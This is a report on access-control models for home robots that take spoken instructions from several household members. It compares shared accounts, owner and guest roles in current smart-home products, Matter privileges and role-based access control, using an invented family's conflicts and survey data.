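# Access control for home robots that take instructions from several people

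## The problem and the terms of access control

Home robots that follow spoken instructions can receive conflicting ones. For example, a mother may tell the family's robot to keep the front door shut, and ten minutes later her six-year-old may ask it to open the door. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what with a system. Its practitioners have worked on similar problems since people first shared computers, and their models are now used for office networks, hospital records and bank accounts. These models are harder to apply to a home robot because people talk to it instead of logging in, sometimes several at once, and some of them are small children. Mistakes can also have physical consequences, such as a front door left open.

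### Home robots in late 2026

As of December 2026, humanoid robots for the home are only beginning to leave trials. Private buyers can order one of them, NEO, from the Californian company 1X. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that from its first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. Early buyers pay $20,000. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

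The Chinese developer GigaAI has put a first batch of 100 SeeLight S1 robots into household testing. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe one that was asked aloud for breakfast in a model apartment in Wuhan. It fetched bread, microwaved some fried chicken and had the food on the table within eight minutes. They also cite people who had tried robot housekeeping and said that tidying four books took more than five minutes. GigaAI planned to open trials in the third quarter of 2026 to homes with elderly residents and children, where conflicting instructions are most likely.

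People operate some of the robots already working in homes. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoids to clean for $30 an hour in a pilot that CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes as open to 1,000 households. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own, so a person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the service was still open only to selected applicants in early December.

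Working unassisted, robots from Figure, another Californian maker, completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Brett Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote when announcing the results that the company had rented the homes. The trials therefore don't show how the robots would handle instructions from a family living there.

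The question of who may give a home robot orders arises even while its hands are clumsy, because it can carry out some orders without them. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a 1X video in which a detached NEO head starts a film on the television after someone asks it to pick one, a request that anyone within earshot could have made.

Instructions can also come from people out of earshot. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, lists a voice interface, a phone app, remote piloting "from anywhere in the world" with a virtual-reality device, and a 1X employee who can supervise the robot remotely at scheduled times while it learns a new chore. One robot may therefore take instructions from a resident, a guest, an owner who is away from home and a member of the maker's staff. A built-in language model interprets spoken instructions. Jang and colleagues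 write that NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it, but they describe no way for it to identify that person.

### The test household

To make the models of access control easier to compare, this report tests them all on one invented household. Ana bought the robot and is its administrator, which means she can add users and change the rules. Ben is her partner. Cal is 15 and Dee is 6. Ben's mother, Ruth, is 79 and takes medicine. Sam babysits on Thursdays. Six conflicts arise among them.

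| Conflict | What happens |
|---|---|
| FRONT DOOR | Dee wants the front door opened after Ana forbade it. |
| DINNER TABLE | Ana tells the robot to clear the table. Ben tells it to leave the table alone. |
| MEDICINE | Ben tells the robot to give Ruth her tablet. Ruth says she has taken it. |
| ICE CREAM | Dee asks for ice cream and says, "Mum said I could." |
| STOP | A visitor shouts "stop". |
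| WHEREABOUTS | Ana asks the robot where Ben went today. |

These cases are difficult because of the people involved. Most require little that makers have not already shown or promised. "Get the door" is one of the sample commands on 1X's page, and Shen and Du saw reports of an S1 clearing a table and loading the dishwasher. Even WHEREABOUTS needs only a robot that remembers some of the day and answers questions about it.

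### The vocabulary

A *principal* is a person on whose authority the robot may act. Not everyone who talks to the robot is a principal. Ana clearly is, but a salesman at the door probably isn't. The visitor in STOP is harder to classify, because a family might want the robot to stop when a stranger tells it to, but to follow no other instructions from strangers.

A *permission* is the right to have the robot perform one kind of action on one kind of thing, such as opening an outside door. A person's permissions may cover opening the fridge but not the front door, even though the robot's arm moves in much the same way for both. Speech also counts as an action. When Ana asks the robot where Ben went, the action is telling and the thing is information about Ben.

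The *policy* is the set of rules that determines which requests the robot may carry out, and the *administrator* is the person who can add users and change that policy. Ana is both a parent and the administrator, so her spoken instructions can be ambiguous. When she says "don't open the front door", she may be giving an instruction for the next few minutes, as Ben could, or setting a lasting rule, which only she can do. FRONT DOOR depends partly on which of these the robot took her to mean.

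*Authentication* is establishing who is making a request. *Authorisation* is deciding whether that person may have the request carried out. The two steps are easy to tell apart on a computer, because a user enters a password first and may be refused access to a folder later. When someone speaks to a robot, a single sentence provides both the request and whatever evidence there is of who made it. In the many homes where the whole family uses one login, the account doesn't help identify the speaker.

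The *enforcement point* is the component that every action must pass through and that blocks what the policy forbids. If a robot checks spoken requests against the policy but sends commands from the phone app straight to its motors, Cal can get around a spoken refusal by using the app. Because NEO has many input channels, it needs the check at a point where they have all joined, close to the motors and the loudspeaker.

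### The access decision as a function

With these terms, authorisation becomes a function in the mathematical sense, a fixed assignment of one output to each combination of inputs:

decide(person, action, thing, circumstances) = allow or deny

The function maps P × A × T × C to {allow, deny}, where P is the set of people who might speak to the robot, A the set of actions, T the set of things and C the set of possible circumstances. The policy is the written rules that produce this mapping.

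A small case outside the six conflicts shows it working. Ana makes a rule about tools: adults may have the robot fetch them, Cal may do so only while an adult is at home, and Dee may not at all. Cal asks for the drill. The robot first has to establish that the voice is Cal's. Its language model turns the sentence into an action (fetch) and a thing (the drill). Its sensors and clock supply the circumstances, including whether Ben is in the house. The function then gives:

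- decide(Cal, fetch, drill, Ben at home) = allow
- decide(Cal, fetch, drill, no adult at home) = deny
- decide(Dee, fetch, drill, Ben at home) = deny

The enforcement point lets the arm move in the first case and blocks it in the other two.

The function must return an answer for every combination, including those that nobody thought about when writing the rules. If no rule covers Sam asking for the drill, the function needs a default that the designer has already chosen. Security engineers usually choose deny, but in a home, a robot that refuses every unforeseen request would soon be useless to a babysitter.

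The function also has no memory. What Ana said ten minutes ago can affect Dee's request only if the robot has stored it, as a rule in the policy or as a fact among the circumstances. The function has no third output for "ask someone". The robot can ask Ana, but her answer changes the circumstances or the policy, and the robot then evaluates the function again. An output of "allow" permits the robot to act but does not require it to.

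The function is too large to write out in full. Six people, twenty kinds of action and fifty kinds of thing make 6,000 combinations, even before counting different circumstances. The established models of access control are largely different ways of deriving the answer for each combination from a short list of rules that a person can read and correct.

Even short rules depend on good inputs, and circumstances are hard for a robot to detect. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) placed robots in homes to give reminders about family routines. Five families reported that the robot had trouble sensing the context or which family members were present. Another family moved dinner out to the patio for several nights, which made it difficult for the robot to give its reminders about phone use at meals. A rule that depends on "while an adult is at home" or "during dinner" would be subject to the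 same errors, because the function would correctly apply the rule to a situation the robot had misread.

### Four questions in one

"Whose instruction should the robot trust?" sounds like one question. It runs together four, and a good answer to any one of them can leave the others open:

1. Who is speaking?
2. May that person ask for this?
3. Which of two allowed instructions wins?
4. Is what the person says true?

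The access decision function determines only what a person may do. The robot must identify the person first, because the person is one of the function's inputs. If Cal imitates Ben well enough to pass for him, the function will correctly determine what Ben may do, even though Cal made the request. In STOP, the robot may have no name to use as that input, only an unfamiliar voice.

The function also cannot resolve a conflict between two allowed instructions, because it checks one request at a time. Suppose the policy lets both Ana and Ben decide what happens to the dinner table. If Ana says "clear it" and Ben says "leave it", the function returns allow for both, and the robot still has no way to choose between them. That choice requires a *precedence rule*, a rule that picks between two instructions which are each allowed but cannot both be carried out. Such a rule might favour the later instruction,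 the more cautious one, or Ana's. The function does not determine which rule to use.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for the social abilities of robots in everyday settings, makes a similar distinction. Keeping track of who asked for what is one skill, which a robot fails by forgetting a request or giving one person's item to another. Handling conflicting requests falls under a separate skill, negotiation and persuasion. In one example, a person asks for scissors, and someone else picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches it. In the model reply, the robot begins by pointing out that the first person had asked for them. For some kinds of conflict, the robot passes if it names the people affected or the household rule at stake, and then proposes a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. It fails if it carries out one side's request regardless. This standard is more demanding than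 a precedence rule, which would only decide whose request prevails, and it assumes that the people involved are willing to negotiate with a robot.

The function evaluates requests, so it does not determine whether statements such as "Mum said I could" and "I've taken it" are true. Dee's sentence reports a *delegation*, in which one person passes a permission to another, usually with limits. Dee may well be entitled to the ice cream if her report is true, but making it up would not change what she is entitled to. Ruth's sentence reports a fact about her own body, not about anyone's authority, and that fact bears on whether a second tablet would harm her. Even if Ben clearly has the right to give the instruction, that does not make her report any less likely to be true.

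The robot's own records can also be wrong, and people seem inclined to believe them. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a family healthcare robot says it is 4 PM and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the user's. The participants were watching a scripted scene and their own medicine was not at stake, so the proportions may differ in real homes.

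Participants' explanations for the mismatch bear more directly on access control. Thirty-five participants thought the most likely cause was that somebody else had changed the information, for instance a partner or a child playing with the robot. About 35% gave this cause in the versions where the robot explained itself and showed its records, compared with under 5% where it offered no explanation. This difference is not very surprising, since the robot's explanation mentioned an iPad and the family sharing account. Still, it suggests that permissions can affect whether a robot's information is accurate. Changing the medicine schedule is a request like any other, and the function can deny it to Dee. That would make the schedule more trustworthy, but it would still record only when Ruth should take her tablet, and Ben and Ruth disagree about whether she did.

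## Shared accounts and the owner-and-guest split

The simplest way to let a whole family use a robot is a *shared account*, a single login that several people use. Nobody has to create users or write rules, but the system cannot tell people apart. For example, Ana sets up the robot with her email address and gives Ben and Cal the password, and everyone else just talks to it.

A shared account in effect removes the person from the access decision function. Write user(p) for the account under which the robot files a request from person p. With separate accounts, user(Ana) and user(Dee) differ. With a shared account they are the same, so whatever rules Ana writes:

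decide(user(Ana), open, front door, circumstances) = decide(user(Dee), open, front door, circumstances)

For any one action on any one thing, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which of the household's six people to allow. A shared account can produce only two of them, allowing everyone or no one. It can still support rules based on circumstances, such as the time of day. Ana can have the robot keep the front door shut after eight in the evening, but the rule then applies to her as well as Dee.

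The robot's log also can't distinguish between people who share an account. It can show that someone using the household account had the robot open the front door at 17:40, but not who. If the time on Ruth's medicine schedule changes, Ana can't tell from the log whether Ben corrected it or Dee was playing with the robot.

### Why the last command wins

People on one account can still contradict each other. A simple device stores only its current setting, which each new command replaces. If Ben sets the thermostat to 19 degrees and Ana then sets it to 22, it stays at 22. The later command takes precedence because the device carries out each permitted command on arrival and keeps no record of whose command it is replacing, not because anyone chose that rule.

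Matter, a common standard for connecting smart-home devices, now lets an app or hub send a thermostat a time-limited suggestion instead of a command. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes today's thermostats as "executing whatever instruction arrives". A thermostat that receives a suggestion first checks it against the user's preferences and current conditions. If someone has just adjusted the thermostat by hand, it can decline a suggestion that arrives moments later from another source and report the reason. This protects a person's recent choice from an automation, but it doesn't help when two people have both given direct commands.

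### Why families share logins

In *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*, Malkin, Luo and colleagues call account sharing today's default and suggest that families have sensible reasons for it. Creating accounts and writing rules takes time upfront, and the benefits may be unclear, distant or absent. People may also avoid rigid rules because they can't foresee who will need access to what. Most people trust those they live with. Malkin and colleagues cite a study in which Zeng and Roesner built an app with several kinds of access control for shared homes, and most participants stopped using the controls and relied on trust instead.

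Research on phones has produced similar findings. *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices* (Jang, Chhabra and Prasad, 2017) summarises two studies in which trust and convenience mattered most when people decided whether to share a device, and several others in which switching profiles took too much effort. Another study found that people usually shared their phones spontaneously, and would be more willing to share them if they could switch to a restricted guest profile easily and subtly. Switching subtly would be difficult with a robot that takes spoken instructions. Ana can hand Ruth a phone in guest mode without comment, but if she tells the robot to treat Ruth as a guest, Ruth will probably hear her.

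Trust also varies within a household. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad cite a study in which couples trusted each other more than they trusted other residents, although some partners withheld information or snooped. A shared account may therefore work well enough for Ana and Ben but poorly for Ana and the babysitter. None of this research involved robots, and families might manage accounts more carefully for a machine that can open doors.

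Malkin and colleagues propose a way to give people separate accounts with less work. In what they call optimistic access control, a new user scans a code on or near the device and can use it immediately. Existing users receive a notification and can revoke the newcomer's access. Across surveys of 604 people, about 20% preferred this kind of scheme to existing methods, and almost 40% did for some uses, such as reviewing data from cameras and smart locks. The respondents were judging a description, so their answers don't show whether they would keep using the scheme.

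The approach depends on people behaving well because others will find out if they don't. Malkin and colleagues expect it to fail with one-time visitors and in abusive relationships. It would also do little about Dee. The version they tested notifies existing users when someone first uses a device, so Ana would learn that Dee had joined but not that she was now asking for the front door.

### What current products offer

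The large smart-home companies have partly replaced the single login with a split between owners and everyone else. Google divides the people in a home into Admins and Members. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* describes an account owner who invites other adults to create profiles. Apple's *Share control of your home* distinguishes the owner from residents and guests.

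| Product | Who can add people | What other users can do | What a voice profile does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | Any Admin | Members have basic device controls. An Admin can also give them access to settings and history. | Mainly personalises |
| Amazon Alexa | The account owner | Invited adults can manage speakers, smart-home devices and shared features, including voice purchasing. | Personalises, and can restrict some purchases |
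| Apple Home | The owner, and anyone allowed to "Add and Edit Accessories" | Residents control all accessories. Guests control chosen doors, locks and other security devices on a schedule. | Plays no part in the sharing roles |

Until recently, Google gave every home member full control, including the ability to add or remove other members. Now a Member needs the Settings permission to change automations or the home's address, and the Activity permission to look through camera and lock history. Child accounts start with both permissions switched off.

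Alexa still works more like a shared account. Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, does not support switching between accounts. One arrangement Amazon recommends is to register all the family's devices under one person's account and create a profile there for each household member. These profiles separate people's music and calendars more than their permissions, since an invited adult can manage almost everything in the home that the owner can.

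Apple's guest role is unusually specific. A guest can operate particular doors at set times, and only while at the house. This would suit Sam, who needs to get in on Thursdays and has no reason to change the heating. Residents have a separate setting for whether they can control accessories while away. A similar setting on a robot would let Cal give it instructions at home but not from school.

All these roles belong to accounts, but a spoken command doesn't include a login. A voice profile could identify the speaker, but the companies use it mostly for personalisation. Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* offers "personal content and features" to people whose voice Alexa recognises. Google lists its equivalent, Voice Match, among personal settings. It also advises homes with more than six members to set up Voice Match first for people who need specific controls, such as children and guests,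 so recognition seems to have some effect on what those people can do.

The clearest restriction is on purchases. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* describes how the owner can limit orders to "Only recognized voices" and then select whose voices to accept. The limit doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and Prime videos.

Amazon leaves Alexa's voice unlocking off until someone enables it in the app. According to eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa*, Alexa then asks for a four-digit PIN before unlocking that lock. A PIN shows only that the speaker knows the number. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad imagine a son who overhears his father's purchasing PIN and orders a games console, and a child could learn a door PIN in the same way. The lock maker's software can't check the speaker's role from Alexa's unlock request, because the request has no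 parameters for a name or role.

Robots already on sale have simpler arrangements. A home robot from Neakasa binds to one phone, whose user can share control with relatives by entering their email addresses. Stuart, Dyson's community manager, explains in *How to add a second user to your robot* that another person connects to a Dyson robot with their own login. The app then asks whether they are the new owner. Someone who answers "No, I'm just using it" can control the schedule, view the robot's maps and monitor it. Stuart mentions no step at which the existing owner approves the new user. Omitting that approval may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner, although its maps show the layout of the home. The maker of a robot with hands would need better evidence of ownership than a user's answer in the app.

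1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for the NEO robot define "you" as the individual placing the pre-order. That definition doesn't settle what the customer's partner or children may tell the robot to do.

### Privileges in the Matter standard

Matter adds another layer of access control on the device itself. Nordic Semiconductor's *Access Control Guide* lists four privileges, and *ACL Cluster*, from the open-source software project Pigweed, defines the upper three. Each privilege includes the ones above it in this table.

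| Privilege | What it adds |
|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state |
| Operate | Using the device's primary function |
| Manage | Changing its lasting configuration |
| Administer | Seeing and changing the access list itself |

Each device keeps an access list. Each entry specifies a privilege, the *subjects* who hold it and the parts of the device it covers. If no entry gives the sender enough privilege for an operation, the device refuses it.

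The subjects in the access control list are controllers, such as a hub or a phone app, rather than people, and the list identifies them by number. If a hub in Ana's kitchen has the Operate privilege on the front-door lock, everyone who gives the hub a command reaches the lock as the same subject. The hub therefore works as a shared account. Even if it can identify Dee as the speaker, the lock has no entry for Dee.

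A home robot could become a controller of this kind. Koetsier writes that 1X employees already use detached NEO heads to connect the devices in their homes. If such a robot had the Operate privilege on the lock, the lock would accept its command whether Ana or Dee had asked for it. The robot's enforcement point would therefore have to apply the family's rules before sending the command. Even then, Dee could ask a smart speaker with its own Operate privilege to work the lock.

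### How the buyer becomes the administrator

Ana became the test household's administrator by buying the robot and setting it up, without the household ever discussing who should have the role. She paid with her card, created an account to register her purchase, and used her phone to connect the robot to the home network. Somebody had to do these practical tasks, and together they gave her control over everyone else's access.

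Matter makes the last step automatic. When a controller sets up a device, the command that adds the device to the network also installs an access entry. This entry grants the Administer privilege to the controller or group of controllers named in the setup, usually the controller doing the setup. Before another company's system can join later, an existing administrator has to reopen the setup process, as the chipmaker Espressif explains.

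Shared accounts also give one person more control than the others. The person who creates an Amazon Family, which links a household's accounts, becomes its Organizer and can invite or remove other members. Amazon lets other adults restart a shared device or check its health, but only the device's owner can deregister it or reset it to factory settings. Amp, which sells a device that households share through memberships, says that account ownership can't be transferred yet and "stays with the original purchaser."

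Malkin and colleagues note that a single administrator can reduce the rest of the household to "passenger users", with limited control over the devices and over data about themselves. Ben, for example, could not add his own mother as a user without asking Ana. The arrangement can also cause problems when the household changes. When someone leaves a Google home, the people who remain lose access to the locks, thermostats and cameras that person set up, but keep the speakers. If a robot followed the same rule and Ana moved out, Ben and Ruth could no longer use it.

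Ana could avoid this by making Ben a second administrator, but then either of them could remove the other. Google warns that an Admin can remove other people, "including you". Jang, Chhabra and Prasad describe an imaginary host who gives a long-term guest administrator rights, then finds that the guest has changed the settings so that the host can't use his own devices. Joint Fabric, a feature of Matter 1.6, lets several controllers administer one network and lets users add or remove administrators separately from devices. It makes shared administration easier to set up, but the couple still have to agree on what each of them may change.

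### Trying the models on the household

DINNER TABLE shows how a shared account can hide a disagreement between users. Ana says "clear the table" and Ben says "leave it", but the commands appear to come from one user who changed their mind. The robot stops with some of the plates in the kitchen, and starts again if Ana repeats herself. Because it follows the most recent command, this can continue until one of them gives up or leaves the room.

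With separate accounts, the robot could at least detect that two people disagree and ask them to settle it. Google's roles would not determine whose instruction it should follow. Ana is an Admin, and Ben might be an Admin or a Member, but clearing a table is ordinary use of a robot, which both levels would presumably allow. An Admin can also manage people, devices and settings, but doesn't get priority for spoken commands. Ana could get her way by removing Ben from the home in the app, but that would be out of proportion to a disagreement about plates.

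In FRONT DOOR, a robot with a shared account can handle Ana's instruction in two ways, and neither does what she wants. If it stores "don't open the front door" as a rule, it will refuse everyone, including Ana when she comes back with the shopping. If it treats her words as a temporary instruction, Dee's request ten minutes later replaces them and the robot opens the door.

The product roles do only slightly better. On Google Home, Dee would be a Member with access to settings and history switched off, but Android Authority lists unlocking doors among the things that children under 13 can do with this limited access. On Apple Home, Dee would have access to every accessory as a resident. As a guest, she could be limited to selected doors other than the front door, but then she couldn't turn on her bedroom lamp. A PIN on the lock would stop Dee at first, but she could use it once she overheard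 someone say it.

A robot maker could instead let only owners tell the robot to open outside doors. The robot would then obey Ana and refuse Dee, but it would also refuse Ruth when her doctor came to the door and Sam when the pizza arrived. To prevent that, Ana would have to make Ruth and Sam owners, which would also let them do everything else that owners can do.

Moving the line or adding more levels doesn't remove this difficulty as long as each level includes all the permissions of the one below. Suppose Ana wants Sam to be able to tell the robot to open the front door but not to fetch things from the bedrooms, and wants the reverse for Dee. If Sam's level is higher than Dee's, Sam also gets Dee's bedroom permission. If Dee's is higher, she also gets Sam's front door permission. If they share a level, they have the same permissions. Ana needs groups of permissions that can differ without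 one containing the other.

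## Permissions by role

Role-based access control (RBAC) provides such groups, called roles. Ana assigns permissions to roles such as parent or babysitter and assigns people to those roles, and people get permissions only through their roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed the model for companies and civilian agencies. Those organisations mostly used discretionary control, in which individual users, typically the owners, decide who may open a file. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that this suited many of them badly because employees rarely own the files they use. According to NIST, a later version became an American industry standard in 2004.

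### Users, roles and sessions

*Role Based Access Control*, NIST's page of frequently asked questions, restates the first rule of the 1992 model, that a person without a role can do nothing on the system except log in. Two other rules let people take only the roles they are entitled to and perform only the actions the administrator has given those roles. A salesman at the test household's door has no role, so the robot would do nothing for him. It would also ignore a visitor who shouted "stop", unless Ana created a role for strangers whose only permission was to stop the robot.

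Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, wrote the model out in terms of sets. With the names that Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, later gave those sets, the core consists of two relations:

- User assignment: UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES
- Permission assignment: PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES

PRMS is the set of permissions. UA pairs people with roles, and PA pairs permissions with roles. In the household, UA contains (Ben, parent) and PA contains (open the front door, parent). One person may have several roles, and several roles may share a permission.

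People use their roles in a *session*, a period during which one user has some or all of their roles switched on. The permissions available in a session *s* are those of all its active roles together:

permissions(*s*) = the union, over every role *r* active in *s*, of { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }

The access decision function then returns allow if the requested permission is in that union and deny if it isn't. It doesn't use its fourth input, the circumstances.

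On an office computer, a session begins when the user logs in. A robot would have to open a session for each person it recognised and choose which of that person's roles to switch on. That choice can determine whether Ana is giving a temporary instruction or making a lasting rule, because Sandhu and colleagues keep the permissions that change the policy in separate administrative roles. If speaking to the robot switches on only Ana's parent role, she can't change the policy by saying "don't open the front door", even if she means it as a lasting rule. To make a lasting rule, she would open the app and switch on the administrator role there.

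### The household's roles and FRONT DOOR

The test household needs five ordinary roles. Ana might fill them like this:

| The robot may, on request | Parent (Ana, Ben) | Grandparent (Ruth) | Babysitter (Sam) | Teenager (Cal) | Young child (Dee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the front door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear the dinner table or leave it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch things from bedrooms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
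| Switch lamps on and off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serve ice cream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look in on Dee at bedtime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bring Ruth's tablet | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order groceries | Yes | No | No | No | No |

When Dee asks the robot to open the front door, it first has to recognise her. It then opens a session with her only role, young child, which lets her have it fetch things from bedrooms and switch lamps. The role doesn't include opening the front door, so the robot refuses, though it still opens the door for Ana, Ruth and Sam. Sam can't send the robot into the bedrooms, even though Dee can. Ranking users from owner to guest couldn't produce this arrangement, because each rank would have all the permissions of the ranks below it.

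Dee would have got the same refusal if Ana had said nothing ten minutes earlier, because permissions in this model are always positive. A person has a permission or lacks it, and the model has no entry that means "forbidden". The "No" cells in the table are pairs missing from PA. Sandhu and colleagues treat a denial as a constraint on the assignments, while Ferraiolo and colleagues leave negative permissions out of the standard but let products add them.

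This matters if Ana meant the door to stay shut for everybody for the next hour. Cal could ask a minute later, and the robot would open it. Ana could remove the door permission from the teenager role and restore it afterwards, but few parents would edit a policy twice for a one-hour ban. RBAC therefore solves FRONT DOOR if Ana meant a standing rule about six-year-olds, but not if she meant a temporary ban.

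### Why roles save less work at home

Large organisations use roles partly because they save the administrator data entry. In a company with 1,000 staff and 200 permissions, giving permissions to each person directly could take up to 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 entries. With 10 roles and one role per person, the administrator makes 1,000 entries to assign people to roles and at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 to assign permissions to roles, for a total of at most 3,000.

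For a home with 6 people, 5 roles and 20 permissions, direct assignment needs at most 6 × 20 = 120 entries, and roles need at most 6 + 5 × 20 = 106. In general, with *u* people holding one role each, *r* roles and *p* permissions, roles lower the maximum only if

*u* + *rp* < *up*, which means *r* < *u* − *u*/*p*

For this home the limit is 5.7 roles. A sixth role would raise the total to 126, more than direct assignment. Roles save work when many people share one, and in the test household only Ana and Ben share a role. Ana's table above has 33 entries, including the six that assign people to roles, while listing each person's permissions separately would take 35.

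A second advantage of roles also shrinks in the home. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations in which a role's permissions changed more slowly than its membership. When a new nurse arrives, for example, the hospital only has to add a name to the role. The reverse is probably true in a family, where people keep the same roles for years while the parents keep revising what a child may do. Ferraiolo and colleagues thought that one core requirement, letting people use several roles at once, made sense with hundreds or thousands of roles but perhaps not with tens.

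A role table is still easy to read. Ana can see what Sam can have the robot do by reading one column, and she can use the same column for next year's babysitter.

### What a senior role inherits

Roles can also inherit from one another. Ferraiolo and colleagues write *r*₁ ⪰ *r*₂ when *r*₁ is the senior role, which has two consequences:

- permissions(*r*₂) ⊆ permissions(*r*₁)
- users(*r*₁) ⊆ users(*r*₂)

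A senior role inherits every permission of the junior role, and its members also count as members of the junior role. In a hospital, a physician inherits the permissions of a health-care provider. In Ana's household, teenager can inherit from young child, grandparent from both teenager and babysitter, and parent from grandparent. Ana then enters only the permissions each role adds. This takes 12 entries, plus 4 for the links between roles and 6 for people. The total is 22 instead of 33, a larger saving than roles alone provided.

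The relation is a partial order, so some roles have no rank relative to each other. For example, neither babysitter nor young child ranks above the other, because each has a permission that the other lacks.

Making parent a senior role to teenager affects which permissions each role inherits. It doesn't make a parent's instruction override a teenager's, though Sandhu and colleagues encourage that misreading a little by writing that hierarchies reflect an organisation's "lines of authority and responsibility". Suppose Ana tells the robot to clear the table and Cal tells it to leave the table alone. Both hold the permission, and the definition includes no way to compare their requests. In an office, the manager's instruction usually prevails because employees have agreed to follow it, not because of the access control software.

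RBAC has no precedence rule, so it doesn't solve DINNER TABLE. Ana and Ben have the same role, so even a robot that wrongly let senior roles overrule junior ones would have no reason to prefer either of them.

Families also disagree about whether anyone should have the last word. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, asked participants about the technology in their own homes. One described a man who sees himself as the head of the family and so believes he should control the cameras. Another contrasted family life with employment and said "ours is built on mutual respect and trust". A robot that ranked family members the way an office ranks staff would suit the man in the first household but offend the second household.

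A senior role doesn't have to inherit all of a junior user's permissions. Sandhu and colleagues describe a *private role* for test engineers who don't want their supervisor to see unfinished work. Ana could do the same for Cal by splitting his role in two. She would keep the shared permissions in teenager and put the private ones, such as opening his desk drawer, in a new role above it. Cal would belong to the new role and inherit the shared permissions. Parents would inherit only from teenager, so they wouldn't get permission to open the drawer.

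### Keeping roles apart

RBAC can also stop one person from combining certain roles. In *static separation of duty*, the administrator names a set of roles and a number *n*, and nobody may belong to *n* or more roles in the set. With *n* = 2, a company might prevent anyone from being both a billing clerk and an accounts receivable clerk, so that fraud would take two people. *Dynamic separation of duty* applies the same limit to the roles a person uses in a single session. A shop worker may be both cashier and cashier supervisor, for example, but can't approve corrections to a cash drawer while working as its cashier.

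The static kind has little use in a family. Sandhu and colleagues exempt "the very smallest" organisations from the usual practice, and in a home with two parents, a purchase that needed both would have to wait whenever one was at work. It also works badly with inheritance. To stop Cal from babysitting, Ana might declare the teenager and babysitter roles incompatible. But in the version by Ferraiolo and colleagues, the limit counts inherited roles, and Ana, Ben and Ruth inherit both, so all three would break the rule.

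Dynamic separation of duty has one good use. It can stop the parent and administrator roles from being active in the same session, so that Ana's spoken instructions can never change the policy by accident. Static and dynamic separation both require a separate account for each person, so a shared login would defeat them.

### What people would allow, and to whom

Ana's table is invented, and a robot maker choosing default settings would want to know what real people would put in one. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States, recruited through the online work platform Mechanical Turk. The survey covered 22 actions of smart-home devices, such as playing music or deleting a lock's log. Each participant saw one action and chose whether each of six people should be able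 to use it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

Averaged over the actions, 93.5% of participants would always allow a spouse, often because they thought marriage should be equal, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. Participants gave the 16-year-old significantly more access than the 8-year-old for 12 of the 17 actions that the survey covered for both. This supports giving Cal and Dee different roles, although several current products have only one kind of child account or none.

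Participants' preferences also differed between actions on the same device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5% would never let the other person play music, but 59.7% would never let them order things online. For a smart lock, an average of 25.6% would never let the other person answer the door (excluding young children, whom the survey didn't cover for this action), while 76.8% would never let them delete the log. Even spouses were given less freedom to delete the log, with 68.4% of participants always allowing it. A policy that allows or denies access to a whole device can't express these preferences. The problem is worse for a robot, because one machine can play music, answer the door and order groceries.

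From the most consistent answers, He and colleagues derived a set of possible defaults:

- Anyone at home may adjust the lights.
- Nobody may delete logs.
- Spouses may do everything else.
- Only spouses may make purchases or use administrative features unconditionally.
- Children of primary-school age may use nothing without supervision.
- Visitors may use devices only while in the house, and never locks, doors or cameras.
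- Babysitters may adjust only the lighting and temperature.

Maximilian Golla, one of the researchers, says in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *More rules for the intelligent household* that users would adjust such settings only if necessary. Malkin and colleagues note that many people express complex preferences but settle for less secure defaults, and this approach would suit them.

However, the defaults for doors look too strict. In He and colleagues' study, 66.7% said that a babysitter should sometimes be able to answer the doorbell, which included the option of unlocking the door remotely. A robot with the proposed default would leave Sam's pizza outside. Participants also worried about being locked out. Among those who would always let someone check the state of a lock, 63.9% of responses called a mistaken refusal a major inconvenience. Some expected that refusing a spouse would cause an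 argument about trust. But 79% of those who would never let the 8-year-old order online thought that mistakenly allowing it would be a major inconvenience.

The survey then asked whether eight circumstances might affect access to the action.

| Circumstance | How often it mattered | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
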